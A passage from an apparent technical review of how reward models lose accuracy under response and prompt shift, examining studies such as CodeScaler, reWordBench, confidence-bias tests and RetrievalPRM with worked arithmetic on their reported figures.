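Lin and colleagues ran two more controlled tests with Gemma-2B, the smallest of their language models. To test response shift, they trained reward models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several language models. They then had UltraFeedback's held-out prompts answered by the standard instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B and by a version trained with iterative DPO, in which a policy repeatedly writes new responses and trains on preferences between them. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the same procedure as the original ones.

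This fits the definition of response shift well, because the generator changed while the prompts and the labelling procedure stayed the same. The second Llama model was an optimized policy, but it was a published model from another project, so its training had not used scores from the Gemma reward models in the test.

To study prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same group of people labelled all three sets.

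The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one under both shifts. Lin and colleagues present these accuracies only in charts and do not state in the text whether new responses or new prompts caused the larger drop.

### Why the two tests do not rank the shifts

Even exact figures would not show which shift does more harm, because the reward models in the two tests had different training data, tasks and labellers. They may also have started from different accuracies, which would affect how the drops compare. For example, a fall from 78% to 70% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 68% to 62%, but it removes a smaller share of the accuracy above chance (29% rather than 33%).

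The response-shift pairs may also be harder to rank. UltraFeedback pairs often compare responses from different language models, while each response-shift pair seems to contain two responses from the same Llama model, which are likely to be closer in quality. In the example above, halving the spread in quality lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%, though the reward model's errors stay the same.

To allow for this, an experimenter could train another reward model on pairs from the Llama generator and test it on new pairs of the same kind. If the UltraFeedback reward model scored 68%, a score of 70% for the new model would mean that the change of generator had lowered accuracy only slightly, while 80% would mean that it had lowered accuracy a good deal.

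The summarization test can isolate prompt shift only if the same generators summarized the Reddit posts and the news articles, and Lin and colleagues do not say whether they did. Even with the same generators, news summaries would differ from summaries of personal stories, so unfamiliar responses could cause some of the loss.

### Training a policy with each type

Lin and colleagues then used each type of reward model to train a policy by iterative DPO. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the winner and loser of a new preference pair. This method selects for errors, since the winner's score tends to be too high and the loser's too low. If all eight responses were equally good and the errors in their scores were standard normal, error alone would produce an average margin of about 2.85 between winner and loser.

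The prompts also differed from those in the reward models' training data, so this experiment combined both shifts. Before the new rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Two rounds with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.9%, while two rounds with the implicit one raised it to only 11.1%. The explicit model was more useful, but both policies improved, so neither reward model failed badly enough in two rounds of selection to make the policy worse.

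### Choosing programs from other model families

Code is useful for testing reward models on new generators, because tests can check whether a program works regardless of which model wrote it. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model of the same name on 52,574 pairs of programs. In each pair, one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. A single model, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote all of these programs during reinforcement learning. On that model's solutions to the same set of problems, CodeScaler ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time.

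The researchers then had two models from other families write eight programs for each of 239 problems from CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming. A reward model chose one program per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with CodeScaler and with two earlier reward models.

| Reward model | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B as generator | Llama-3.1-8B as generator |
|---|---|---|
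| None (one program per problem) | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion parameters | 23.8% | 20.1% |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion parameters | 25.1% | 21.8% |

CodeScaler raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 60 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 38 to 52 for Llama. It is a further-trained version of the Skywork model, which raised the totals to 52 and 47. This further training, on one family's programs, therefore seems to have helped it judge programs from other families. Its lead over AceCodeRM was three problems with one generator and four with the other, which could easily be chance.

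These results don't show how much the change of model family reduced CodeScaler's performance, because Zhu and colleagues give no matching result for a Qwen generator. The possible improvement depends on how often at least one of the eight programs is correct. If DeepSeek-Coder produced at least one correct program among the eight for 30% of the problems, CodeScaler would have achieved 58% of the possible improvement. At 40% of the problems, it would have achieved 31%.

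The benefit also persisted when the programming language changed. CodeScaler was trained on Python programs. Using it to choose among eight programs from Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 4.1 points in Python, 8.0 in Java, 5.2 in C++, 3.6 in Go and 1.2 in JavaScript. Zhu and colleagues suggest that CodeScaler learned to recognize correct logic, which differs little between programming languages.

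### From best-of-8 to reinforcement learning

A reward model that chooses well among eight programs may still work poorly for training a policy. Zhu and colleagues measured both uses on four programming benchmarks. The first column of figures gives the average percentage of problems solved when a reward model chose from a fixed generator's programs. The second gives the percentage solved by Qwen3-8B-Base after training with each reward model, compared with 25.0% before training.

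| Reward model | Best-of-8 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion parameters | 38.2% | 35.4% |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 40.5% | 33.2% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 44.2% | 38.6% |

The smallest CodeScaler model was the worst at best-of-8 selection, but it trained a better policy than Skywork or AceCodeRM did. Skywork came second in best-of-8 and last in reinforcement learning. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 42.9% for the largest CodeScaler model's best-of-8 result, which would leave it in first place.)

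When training with CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues gave a reward of zero to any response without a single, syntactically valid block of code, so the policy was not rewarded for broken programs that scored highly. Adding the same safeguards to Skywork's training raised its average from 29.3% to about 32.0%, still below the result for the smallest CodeScaler model.

The source of the training pairs may explain much of the remaining difference. Zhu and colleagues collected programs from a policy during reinforcement learning and discarded those from the first 100 of 250 steps. CodeScaler therefore learned from the kinds of programs that a partly trained policy writes. The policy's reward came from test results, so its training did not favor programs that CodeScaler scores wrongly. But CodeScaler also had high-quality labels, and the comparison with Skywork and AceCodeRM does not separate the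 effect of this advantage from that of the choice of generator.

When Zhu and colleagues extended one training run from 250 to 650 steps, CodeScaler's scores and the percentage of problems solved both kept rising, so the longer run did not reveal overoptimization. A reward model's scores can remain useful while a policy is optimized against them, at least in a run of this length.

CodeScaler still made systematic mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found 347 groups of responses in which it gave the highest score to a wrong program even though the group contained a correct one. These wrong programs were 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first in other groups.

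### Accuracy on the current policy's responses

Best-of-8 results and final success rates are indirect measures of what happens to a reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a more direct measure, which is how often the reward model ranks two responses from the current policy in the same order as a gold reward model. Repeating this measurement during training shows how the reward model's accuracy shifts as training changes the policy.

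They report this measurement for a toy problem with a single prompt, where each response is a point in a square and the true reward has peaks and dips across the square. The reward model is a neural network with four hidden units, trained on points that the initial policy chose. It was accurate at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy began choosing points elsewhere in the square. The true reward rose and then fell. Since there was only one prompt, response shift must have caused the drop in accuracy.

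With only four hidden units, the network cannot reproduce every peak and dip, so training makes it accurate where the initial policy's points are common and less accurate elsewhere. More points from the initial policy would not fix this. Reweighting the same training points by their probability ratios made the network more accurate near the current policy, without any new labels.

They argue that the same thing happens with language models, because no reward model can represent human preferences exactly. If a larger reward model represented them closely enough, more labels on ordinary responses could eventually make it accurate on unusual ones too, as long as the original generator sometimes wrote unusual responses. The toy problem shows that optimization can make a reward model less accurate, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a large reward model loses.

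For actual language models, the researchers report win rates instead of accuracy. In one summarization experiment, a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's summaries to the reference summaries 59.6% of the time after standard training and 71.7% of the time with the new method. But the new method also changed the KL penalty to keep each new policy close to the previous one instead of the original. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, so it could account for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

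The correction to the reward model was also slight. Full probability ratios would have made training unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. Even a pair that was a million times as likely under the current policy would count for at most 1.4% more. The higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that the original reward model had become inaccurate.

### Reward models that reason before judging

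Generative reward models write their judgements as text. Some give only a verdict, while others reason about the responses first. Reasoning might make a reward model less dependent on superficial features and so more reliable on unfamiliar responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested both types on creative writing and found that the reasoning models were better at judging a fixed set of stories but usually worse at training a policy.

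The reward models learned from pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, itself trained on Reddit votes, labeled the pairs. At every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on held-out stories more often than those that gave only a verdict.

Raychev and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies by online DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences between the current policy's responses. The prompts came from the same broad source as before, but the stories changed both because a language model wrote them instead of people and because training favoured stories that the reward model ranked higher.

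In seven of eight combinations of policy and reward model sizes, the policy trained with a verdict-only reward model reached a higher peak rating from the gold model than the one trained with a reasoning reward model. Across all eight, its peak was an average of 126 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Its rating also fell less after the peak, by an average of 60 points compared with 130.

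Further training could make a reasoning reward model more accurate on familiar responses but less useful for training a policy. One version with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of the human-written pairs, and a later version agreed on 82.3%, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better.

The reasoning models may have lost more accuracy on the policies' stories, but the experiment does not show this directly. Raychev and colleagues could not reliably match verdicts to individual responses, so they do not report how often each reward model agreed with the gold model on those stories. The training methods also differed. The verdict-only models learned from labelled examples and the reasoning models from reinforcement learning, so the reversal could come from the training method and have little to do with reasoning.

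The gold model may also have been wrong about the new stories, because it too was trained on human writing and the policies' stories had become very different from that. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line. The gold model also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared some of the verdict-only models' biases.

As a partial check, Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare the two types of policy at their peaks. It chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%), which is compatible with a moderate advantage for either type. To find out which reward models had become less accurate, the researchers would need human comparisons of stories from early and late in training, and each reward model's verdict on the same pairs.

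## Which features of responses cause the loss

A new generator's responses can differ from the old one's in length, layout, wording and tone at once, so a fall in accuracy after the switch isn't enough to identify which difference caused it. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, a reward model that favours a certain layout needs training pairs in which layout varies independently of quality, and adding more pairs of the old kind won't provide that variation.

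### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test starts with a pair of responses, one of which is known to be better. The experimenter changes a single feature without altering content or correctness, then checks whether the reward model still ranks the same response higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, made by applying 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench. The paper tests ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024.

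Wu and colleagues mainly compare which response the reward model prefers before and after an edit, because few edits leave quality exactly the same. Quotation marks around a response make it look slightly worse, so a slightly lower score may be fair. But if both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

Reward models lose much more accuracy when the two responses in a pair are edited differently than when both get the same edit. Adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs, which doesn't change what they do, lowered accuracy by 8 points or less for nine of the ten reward models. Adding "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the incorrect one lowered accuracy by 35 to 86 points, and eight of the ten models ended up below 50%. Making the same edit to both responses imitates a generator that writes everything in a new way, and much of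 the effect cancels. Opposite edits show how strongly a feature can affect scores, but they exaggerate the loss to expect from such a generator.

A correlation between a feature and the score is weaker evidence. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the median length was 1,211 words for 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 453 words for 1,000 with low rewards. The reward may favour length, but the longer solutions may also be more complete.

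### When a feature stops tracking quality

A reward model can rely on a superficial feature without losing accuracy as long as the feature correlates with quality. If the longer response is better in 70% of training pairs, a reward model that always picks the longer response is right on 70% of them. If the longer response is better in only 50% of a new generator's pairs, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, although its rule and the annotators' standards have not changed. If the new generator pads its weaker answers, so that the longer response is better in only 30% of pairs, accuracy falls to 30%, which is worse than guessing.

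Real reward models also respond to substance. Suppose substance determines a model's choice on 60% of pairs, and 85% of those choices are right, while length determines its choice on the other 40%. Its accuracy is 79% on pairs like the training data and 71% on the new generator's pairs. The 8-point loss is the share of pairs decided by length (40%) times the fall in length's accuracy (20 points, from 70% to 50%).

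Even if the old and new generators write equally long responses on average, the reward model will lose accuracy when length correlates with quality in one generator's pairs but not in the other's. A developer would therefore not detect the problem by comparing average lengths.

### Length

Length is hard to test by itself, because a longer response also has more content, and padding may make the response worse. Wu and colleagues tried adding a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true" five times to the prompt and to both responses. Nine reward models lost between 0 and 7 points, and the tenth gained 13. Since both responses grew by a similar amount, this edit barely tests whether a reward model prefers the longer of two responses.

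*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models by inserting redundant steps that restated or checked earlier ones. The added steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions.

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, the effect is simple arithmetic. Adding m steps with an average score of r′ to k steps with an average of r changes the solution's score by

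m/(k + m) × (r′ − r)

For example, adding two restatements that score 0.95 to eight steps that average 0.70 raises the average to 0.75. A restatement can easily score above average because repeating something already established is safe. If restatements scored below average, adding them would lower the score.

Shihab and colleagues also measured the correlation between score and correctness, because a higher score alone does not show a loss of accuracy. About half of the solutions they used contained a deliberately inserted error. For Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, redundant steps reduced the correlation from 0.38 to 0.25, making its scores less informative.

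Annotators checked a sample of the edited solutions from all the tests. In those with redundant steps, the final answer was unchanged 99.2% of the time and the reasoning was still valid 96.4% of the time, so wrong labels can't explain much of the loss. The extra length of the wrong programs that CodeScaler ranked first may not explain their ranking, because those programs differed in other ways too.

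### Formatting and layout

The table shows accuracy before and after five of the edits in *reWordBench* for four of the ten reward models. All the edits except the last two changed the prompt as well as the responses.

| Edit | Skywork-Llama, 8B | URM-Llama, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Gemma, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 88% → 86% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
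| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 84% → 60% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Swapped answer formats (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 98% → 91% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |
| Shortened names and spacing (Python) | 93% → 91% | 86% → 85% | 96% → 94% | 80% → 62% |

Adding extra spaces or putting quotation marks around every text hardly mattered. Replacing letters with ones that look the same to a reader caused a large loss, because a language model processes them as different characters. Few generators write this way, so the result is better evidence about damaged text than about a new model's style.

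Swapping the answer formats is a better guide to how a new generator might affect a reward model. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the final answer is always in a LaTeX box in the correct solution and under an "# Answer" heading in the incorrect one. A reward model could get every pair right by looking for the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the question or the reasoning, accuracy fell for nine of the ten reward models, by 2 to 23 points.

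This is a true loss of accuracy, and only the responses changed. It resembles the length example, with the box as the feature that used to go with quality. The swap is a worst case because the box is now on the wrong answer. If both solutions used a box, the Skywork-Llama model's accuracy would probably be between 73% and 95%, so its original 95% probably overstates how well it judges mathematics. The edit also lowered the scores of correct solutions and raised those of incorrect ones, as we would expect if the model prefers boxed answers.

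Another edit made the two programs in a pair almost identical in text. Wu and colleagues pasted the incorrect program after the correct one, and vice versa. The added code never runs, because each program returns its result first. Seven of the ten reward models fell below 50% accuracy, and three of those were right only 13% to 21% of the time. Random choices would be right about 50% of the time, so these three must have systematically preferred the program that ended with the correct code. A human reviewer would also dislike the unused code, but in both programs.

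### Wording and paraphrase

In *reWordBench*, rewording lowered the Skywork-Llama model's accuracy from 91% to 75%, a loss of 39% of its above-chance accuracy, and InternLM2's from 88% to 80%, a loss of 21%. But a language model had paraphrased both the prompts and the responses, so the responses may not account for the whole loss. In the same benchmark, Wu and colleagues changed only the prompts, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and explaining the code, and accuracy fell by 5 to 64 points.

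Razin and colleagues paraphrased only the responses, so their experiment is cleaner evidence that wording alone can reduce accuracy. They also checked the paraphrases more thoroughly than Wu and colleagues did, so the labels are less likely to be outdated.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the same benchmark to reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and describes large drops in accuracy from minor edits. By contrast, *Reward Under Attack*, a study of process reward models, found that rewording a correct solution barely changed its score, though the models often missed errors that the researchers had put into the reasoning. These findings are compatible because a small change in score can reverse a close comparison between two chat responses, but matters little when a clearly correct solution is scored alone.

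Wu and colleagues also tried to train the dependence on wording away. They paraphrased the training responses and added a penalty to the loss:

α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here ỹ is a paraphrase of response y, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the average loss from all the edits on RewardBench's harder chat questions from 16.6 points to 8.7. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples without the penalty reduced it to 12.9.

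Part of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the unedited pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The penalty would therefore help a developer only if enough of the new responses differed from the old ones. It also reduced the losses from edits other than paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that paraphrasing the training prompts worked less well in preliminary tests than paraphrasing the responses. This fits the view that responses are the weaker point.

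### Stated confidence

A generator can also change how confident its responses sound. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding a confidence score to the end of RewardBench responses. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3. They also added an instruction before the question to include a confidence score, so that the number's meaning was clear.

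In the first test, each reward model scored two copies of the same response, one with high confidence and one with low. When the response was the preferred one from its original pair, ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings, scored the confident copy higher 97% of the time. That is reasonable, since a good answer deserves confidence, but ArmoRM also scored the confident copy higher 87% of the time when the response was the rejected one. Tulu-2-DPO, an implicit reward model, scored the confident copy higher about 60% of the time for both preferred and rejected responses.

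Leng and colleagues then gave the better response low confidence and the worse response high confidence. The accuracies below follow from their counts.

| Reward model | Original responses | Confidence reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 64% |

The second test also added the instruction and had no version with equal confidence on both sides, so the instruction could have caused some of the loss. But it can't account for the choices between copies that were identical except for the number.

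Reversing the confidence in every pair is much harsher than a normal change of generator. If a new generator instead randomly gave one response in each pair high confidence and the other low confidence, half of the pairs would be reversed. ArmoRM's accuracy would then be at most (41% + 100%)/2, or about 70%, even if it got the other half all right. If the generator stated high confidence in every response, most of the bias would cancel.

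The bias may come from a broader preference for assertive language. It probably did not come from stated confidence scores in the training data, because preference datasets generally contain no requests for them. Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training reward models further on copies of responses with high and low stated confidence, using a loss that rewarded high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. On GSM8K, a Llama policy trained with the corrected reward model was 2.73 points more accurate than one trained in the usual way, and the expected calibration error of its stated confidence in its own answers was 6.44 points lower.

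### Reasoning style

Two correct solutions to a problem can look very different. One may contain only the steps that lead to the answer, while another includes an abandoned attempt, the word "wait", and a new start. Process reward models are especially vulnerable to such differences because they score every step.

Shihab and colleagues also reordered steps that didn't depend on one another. This reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness from 0.38 to 0.23 and raised the scores of 32.8% of solutions by more than a tenth. Reordering preserved the reasoning less reliably than adding restatements did. Annotators found that it damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of sampled cases, and the researchers removed such cases from the results. They report that adding empty expressions of certainty, such as "clearly" and "by definition", also distorted the scores. The five process reward models had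 different weaknesses, and those that did better on ordinary solutions were not reliably more robust.

Style can outweigh logic partly because correct steps are so common. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step eight, its first seven steps still get positive labels. A model trained on such data can do well by giving high scores to any fluent, locally plausible step.

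Longer reasoning also gives a reward model more chances to make a mistake. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues, with some experimental support, that process reward models become less reliable as reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model judges each step correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error makes its verdict on the whole solution wrong. It would judge a 10-step solution correctly about 90% of the time and a 100-step solution about 37% of the time.

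Reward models may also misjudge self-correction. A mistaken step should get a low score even if the next step repairs it and the final answer is right. But a reward model trained mostly on solutions without such repairs may give the repairs low scores too.

### A process reward model on reasoning models' solutions

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could guide models that reason at length before answering. At each step, the generator wrote five possible continuations, each ending at a blank line, and continued from the one the reward model scored highest.

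The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one unguided attempt and with guidance. The first three generators are reasoning models and the other four are standard mathematics models.

| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
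| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

Guidance helped the standard models in all twelve comparisons, by 1.1 to 14.6 points. It hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. In the ninth, the DeepSeek-R1 model gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, which contradicts the paper's statement that guidance consistently failed to help reasoning models. Its guided score is also the only one in the table that exceeds the share of problems solved at least once in four unguided attempts (32% in this case), so it may be a misprint.

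The problems were the same for every generator, so the contrast must come from the generators and their responses. It doesn't show that the reward model judged the reasoning models' steps less accurately, because some of these models had little to gain from selection. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four attempts, while Mathstral went from 40% to 58%. A shortage of better candidates could explain why guidance didn't help, but not why it hurt. The losses on MATH-500 are also small for a test with 500 problems, where an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points.

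DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't write out long deliberations, and guidance helped it on all three benchmarks. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect long deliberation more than reinforcement learning as the cause of the loss.

Dontsov and colleagues examined the reward model with linear probes, simple regressions that predict its final score from the activations in one layer. The early layers predicted almost nothing about the scores of standard models' steps, but the second layer explained over 60% of the variation in the scores of reasoning models' steps. The researchers take this as evidence that the reward model was relying on superficial patterns. But the probes don't test whether the scores are right, and the second layer may predict them well because deliberations contain many routine steps that are easy to score.

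### Do the formatting features show a cause?

Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model to identify those patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates another network's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it responds to. The autoencoder that Dontsov and colleagues analysed had 32,768 features and was trained on a layer about halfway through the reward model.

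For each feature, they compared the average activation on reasoning models' text, A, with the average on standard models' text, B:

preference = A/(A + B)

They kept features with a preference above 0.7, meaning that A was more than 2.3 times B. They tested each candidate on 72 comparisons between sets of solutions, then checked it on another 36. Fifty features remained. Ten responded to mathematical content, such as equations, words like "remainder" and "slope", or phrases common in solutions. The other 40 responded to details such as white space, special characters and punctuation.

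The paper's figure of 80% is 40 out of 50 features, which were all selected because they were more active on reasoning models' text. These 50 make up about 0.1% of the autoencoder's features, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of what the reward model computes concerns formatting.

The count also doesn't show that formatting caused the poor guidance. Reasoning models format their text differently, so a search for features that distinguish the two kinds of text will find features that detect formatting. It would find them even in a reward model whose scores didn't depend on formatting, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations, not to predict the score. Averaging over tokens keeps longer texts from inflating the totals, but it doesn't remove other differences that come with length.

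The researchers' description of the remaining features is also puzzling. They report that 99% of all features had a preference below 0.1, and conclude that those features hardly distinguish the two kinds of text. But by their formula, a feature equally active on both would score 0.5. A score below 0.1 means that the feature was either more than nine times as active on standard models' text or inactive on both.

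A causal test would switch off the 40 formatting features and measure the scores and the guided results again. If this made guidance useful for Qwen3-8B, formatting would be a likely cause. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a similar intervention. It labels steps that earn high scores without good reasoning, finds the autoencoder features that distinguish them from normal steps, and removes those features' influence on the score. A simpler test would put the reasoning models' solutions into the standard models' layout, without changing the words, and score them again.

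### Unequal scores for equally good responses

Accuracy does not measure some effects of style. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. The winner of the women's singles and a winner of the men's doubles are equally good answers, so a reward model should score them equally. Benchmarks rarely check this, because they usually contain pairs in which one response is better.

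Viswanathan and colleagues distinguish a reward model's discriminative ability from its specificity. Discriminative ability is the probability that the model scores the better of two responses higher. Specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good responses the same score, counting a difference smaller than a tolerance ε as a tie. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and very poor specificity.

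Suppose responses fall into quality levels one point apart, and style adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each score. A better response always wins, because style can't close a gap of a full point. For two responses at the same level, however, specificity is

ε(2 − ε)

If scores within 0.1 of each other count as tied, the reward model would score equally good responses as tied 19% of the time, even though it would correctly rank every pair in which one response is better.

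Such differences do not reduce accuracy until the gaps in quality shrink. If a new generator's responses differed in quality by only half a point, the same effect of style would make the reward model rank the worse one higher in 12.5% of pairs in this example, even though the model relies on style no more than before.

Training a policy can make these differences a problem sooner, because the policy can raise its score through style alone. In a simulation, Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies on a mix of two rewards, one for following instructions and an irrelevant one for style. The policies overdid the style and became worse at following instructions.

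Their remedy uses dropout to estimate how reliable the scores are, then groups responses whose scores are too close to separate reliably and gives each group a single reward. In the simulation, the grouped rewards preserved performance on the main task. With published reward models, models trained on the grouped rewards never did significantly worse on tests of instruction following and mathematics than models trained on the original scores, and often did much better. Grouping loses some of the distinction between good responses and slightly better ones. It also can't remove a large, consistent bias such as ArmoRM's preference for stated confidence, which would put equally good responses in different groups.

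## When new questions or tasks cost as much or more

In chat and summarization, a reader can often tell which of two responses is better without much work, but judging a response in mathematics, programming and agent tasks means solving part of the problem. If the problem is too hard or too unfamiliar, the reward model may prefer the worse response regardless of where the responses came from. This is the strongest reason to doubt that new responses generally do more harm than new prompts.

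### Judging as partial solving

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives this example problem. Five different numbers, added in pairs, make 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107, 108, 109 and 111. What is the largest of the five?

Suppose one solution gives the answer 57 and another gives 58. Each of the five numbers appears in four of the ten pairwise sums, which total 1,056, so the numbers add up to 264. The two smallest add up to 101 and the two largest to 111, which leaves 52 for the middle one. The second-highest sum, 109, must be the middle number plus the largest, so the largest is 57. A reward model that can't do this reasoning can judge the two solutions by little except how they are written.

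Suppose a reward model picks the right solution 95% of the time when it can follow the mathematics and 55% of the time when it can't, because correct solutions tend to be slightly better written. If it can follow 80% of the familiar questions, its accuracy on them is 87%. If it can follow only 30% of the new questions, its accuracy on them is 67%. Suppose instead that the questions stay the same but a new generator writes its wrong solutions just as well as its right ones. Style no longer helps, so accuracy drops to 50% on the questions the reward model can't follow, but overall accuracy falls only from 87% to 86%.

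Canceling the prompt-only term doesn't help in this example, because the reward model's mistake is about which response answers the question. The example assumes that both generators' solutions are equally easy to follow. If the new generator skipped steps or made subtler mistakes, response shift would cause a drop of more than one point.

### Question shift and step shift

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input that cause trouble for process reward models. Question shift, which they call question OOD, occurs when the problems differ from those in the training data. Step shift, or step OOD, occurs when a different model solves the same problems in a different way. On the five-number problem, for example, GPT-4o analysed and calculated, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tried possibilities and got the answer wrong.

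The two terms correspond roughly to prompt shift and response shift. But a harder question also changes the steps any generator writes, so question shift usually introduces some unfamiliar steps.

RetrievalPRM tries to remedy this by giving the reward model worked examples. It takes them from two datasets of solutions with a label on each step. PRM800K has human labels and uses questions from the MATH dataset, while Math-Shepherd has automatic labels and also covers the school problems in GSM8K. RetrievalPRM finds the questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's and puts them, with their labelled solutions, at the start of the reward model's input. It then searches the solutions to similar questions for steps that resemble the one being judged. Searching for questions first avoids misleading matches, since the letter p may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability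 in another.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on PRM800K and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct solutions. The table shows the results with each kind of retrieval.

| Retrieved examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
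|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Retrieving questions added 5.1 points and retrieving steps added 3.1, but these gains don't establish that unfamiliar questions were the bigger problem. The retrieved questions come with solutions, so they supply relevant steps too. Once the model had them, separately retrieved steps added only another 0.8 points. The gain from a remedy also may not match the harm from a shift. If unfamiliar questions did great damage that similar examples could not repair, question retrieval would show only a small gain.

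Question retrieval helped most on GSM8K, where it added 9.3 points. The model was trained on PRM800K, whose questions come from MATH, so GSM8K's questions were new to it, but the search could find close matches in Math-Shepherd. On Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, step retrieval added more than question retrieval (5.4 points against 3.5).

The researchers report that RetrievalPRM's advantage grows with difficulty. Its lead over the next-best open process reward model on each set of problems rises from 3.8 points on GSM8K to 13.0 on Omni-MATH. Retrieval can't be the whole reason, because the gain over the same model without retrieval was largest on GSM8K, at 9.0 points, and only 6.4 on Omni-MATH.

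### Unfamiliar questions and harder questions

All the process reward models in the ProcessBench comparison did worse on competition problems. The open model with the next-best average, which Qwen's developers also trained on PRM800K, fell from 62.6 on MATH to 44.3 on Omni-MATH, and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.6 to 21.0.

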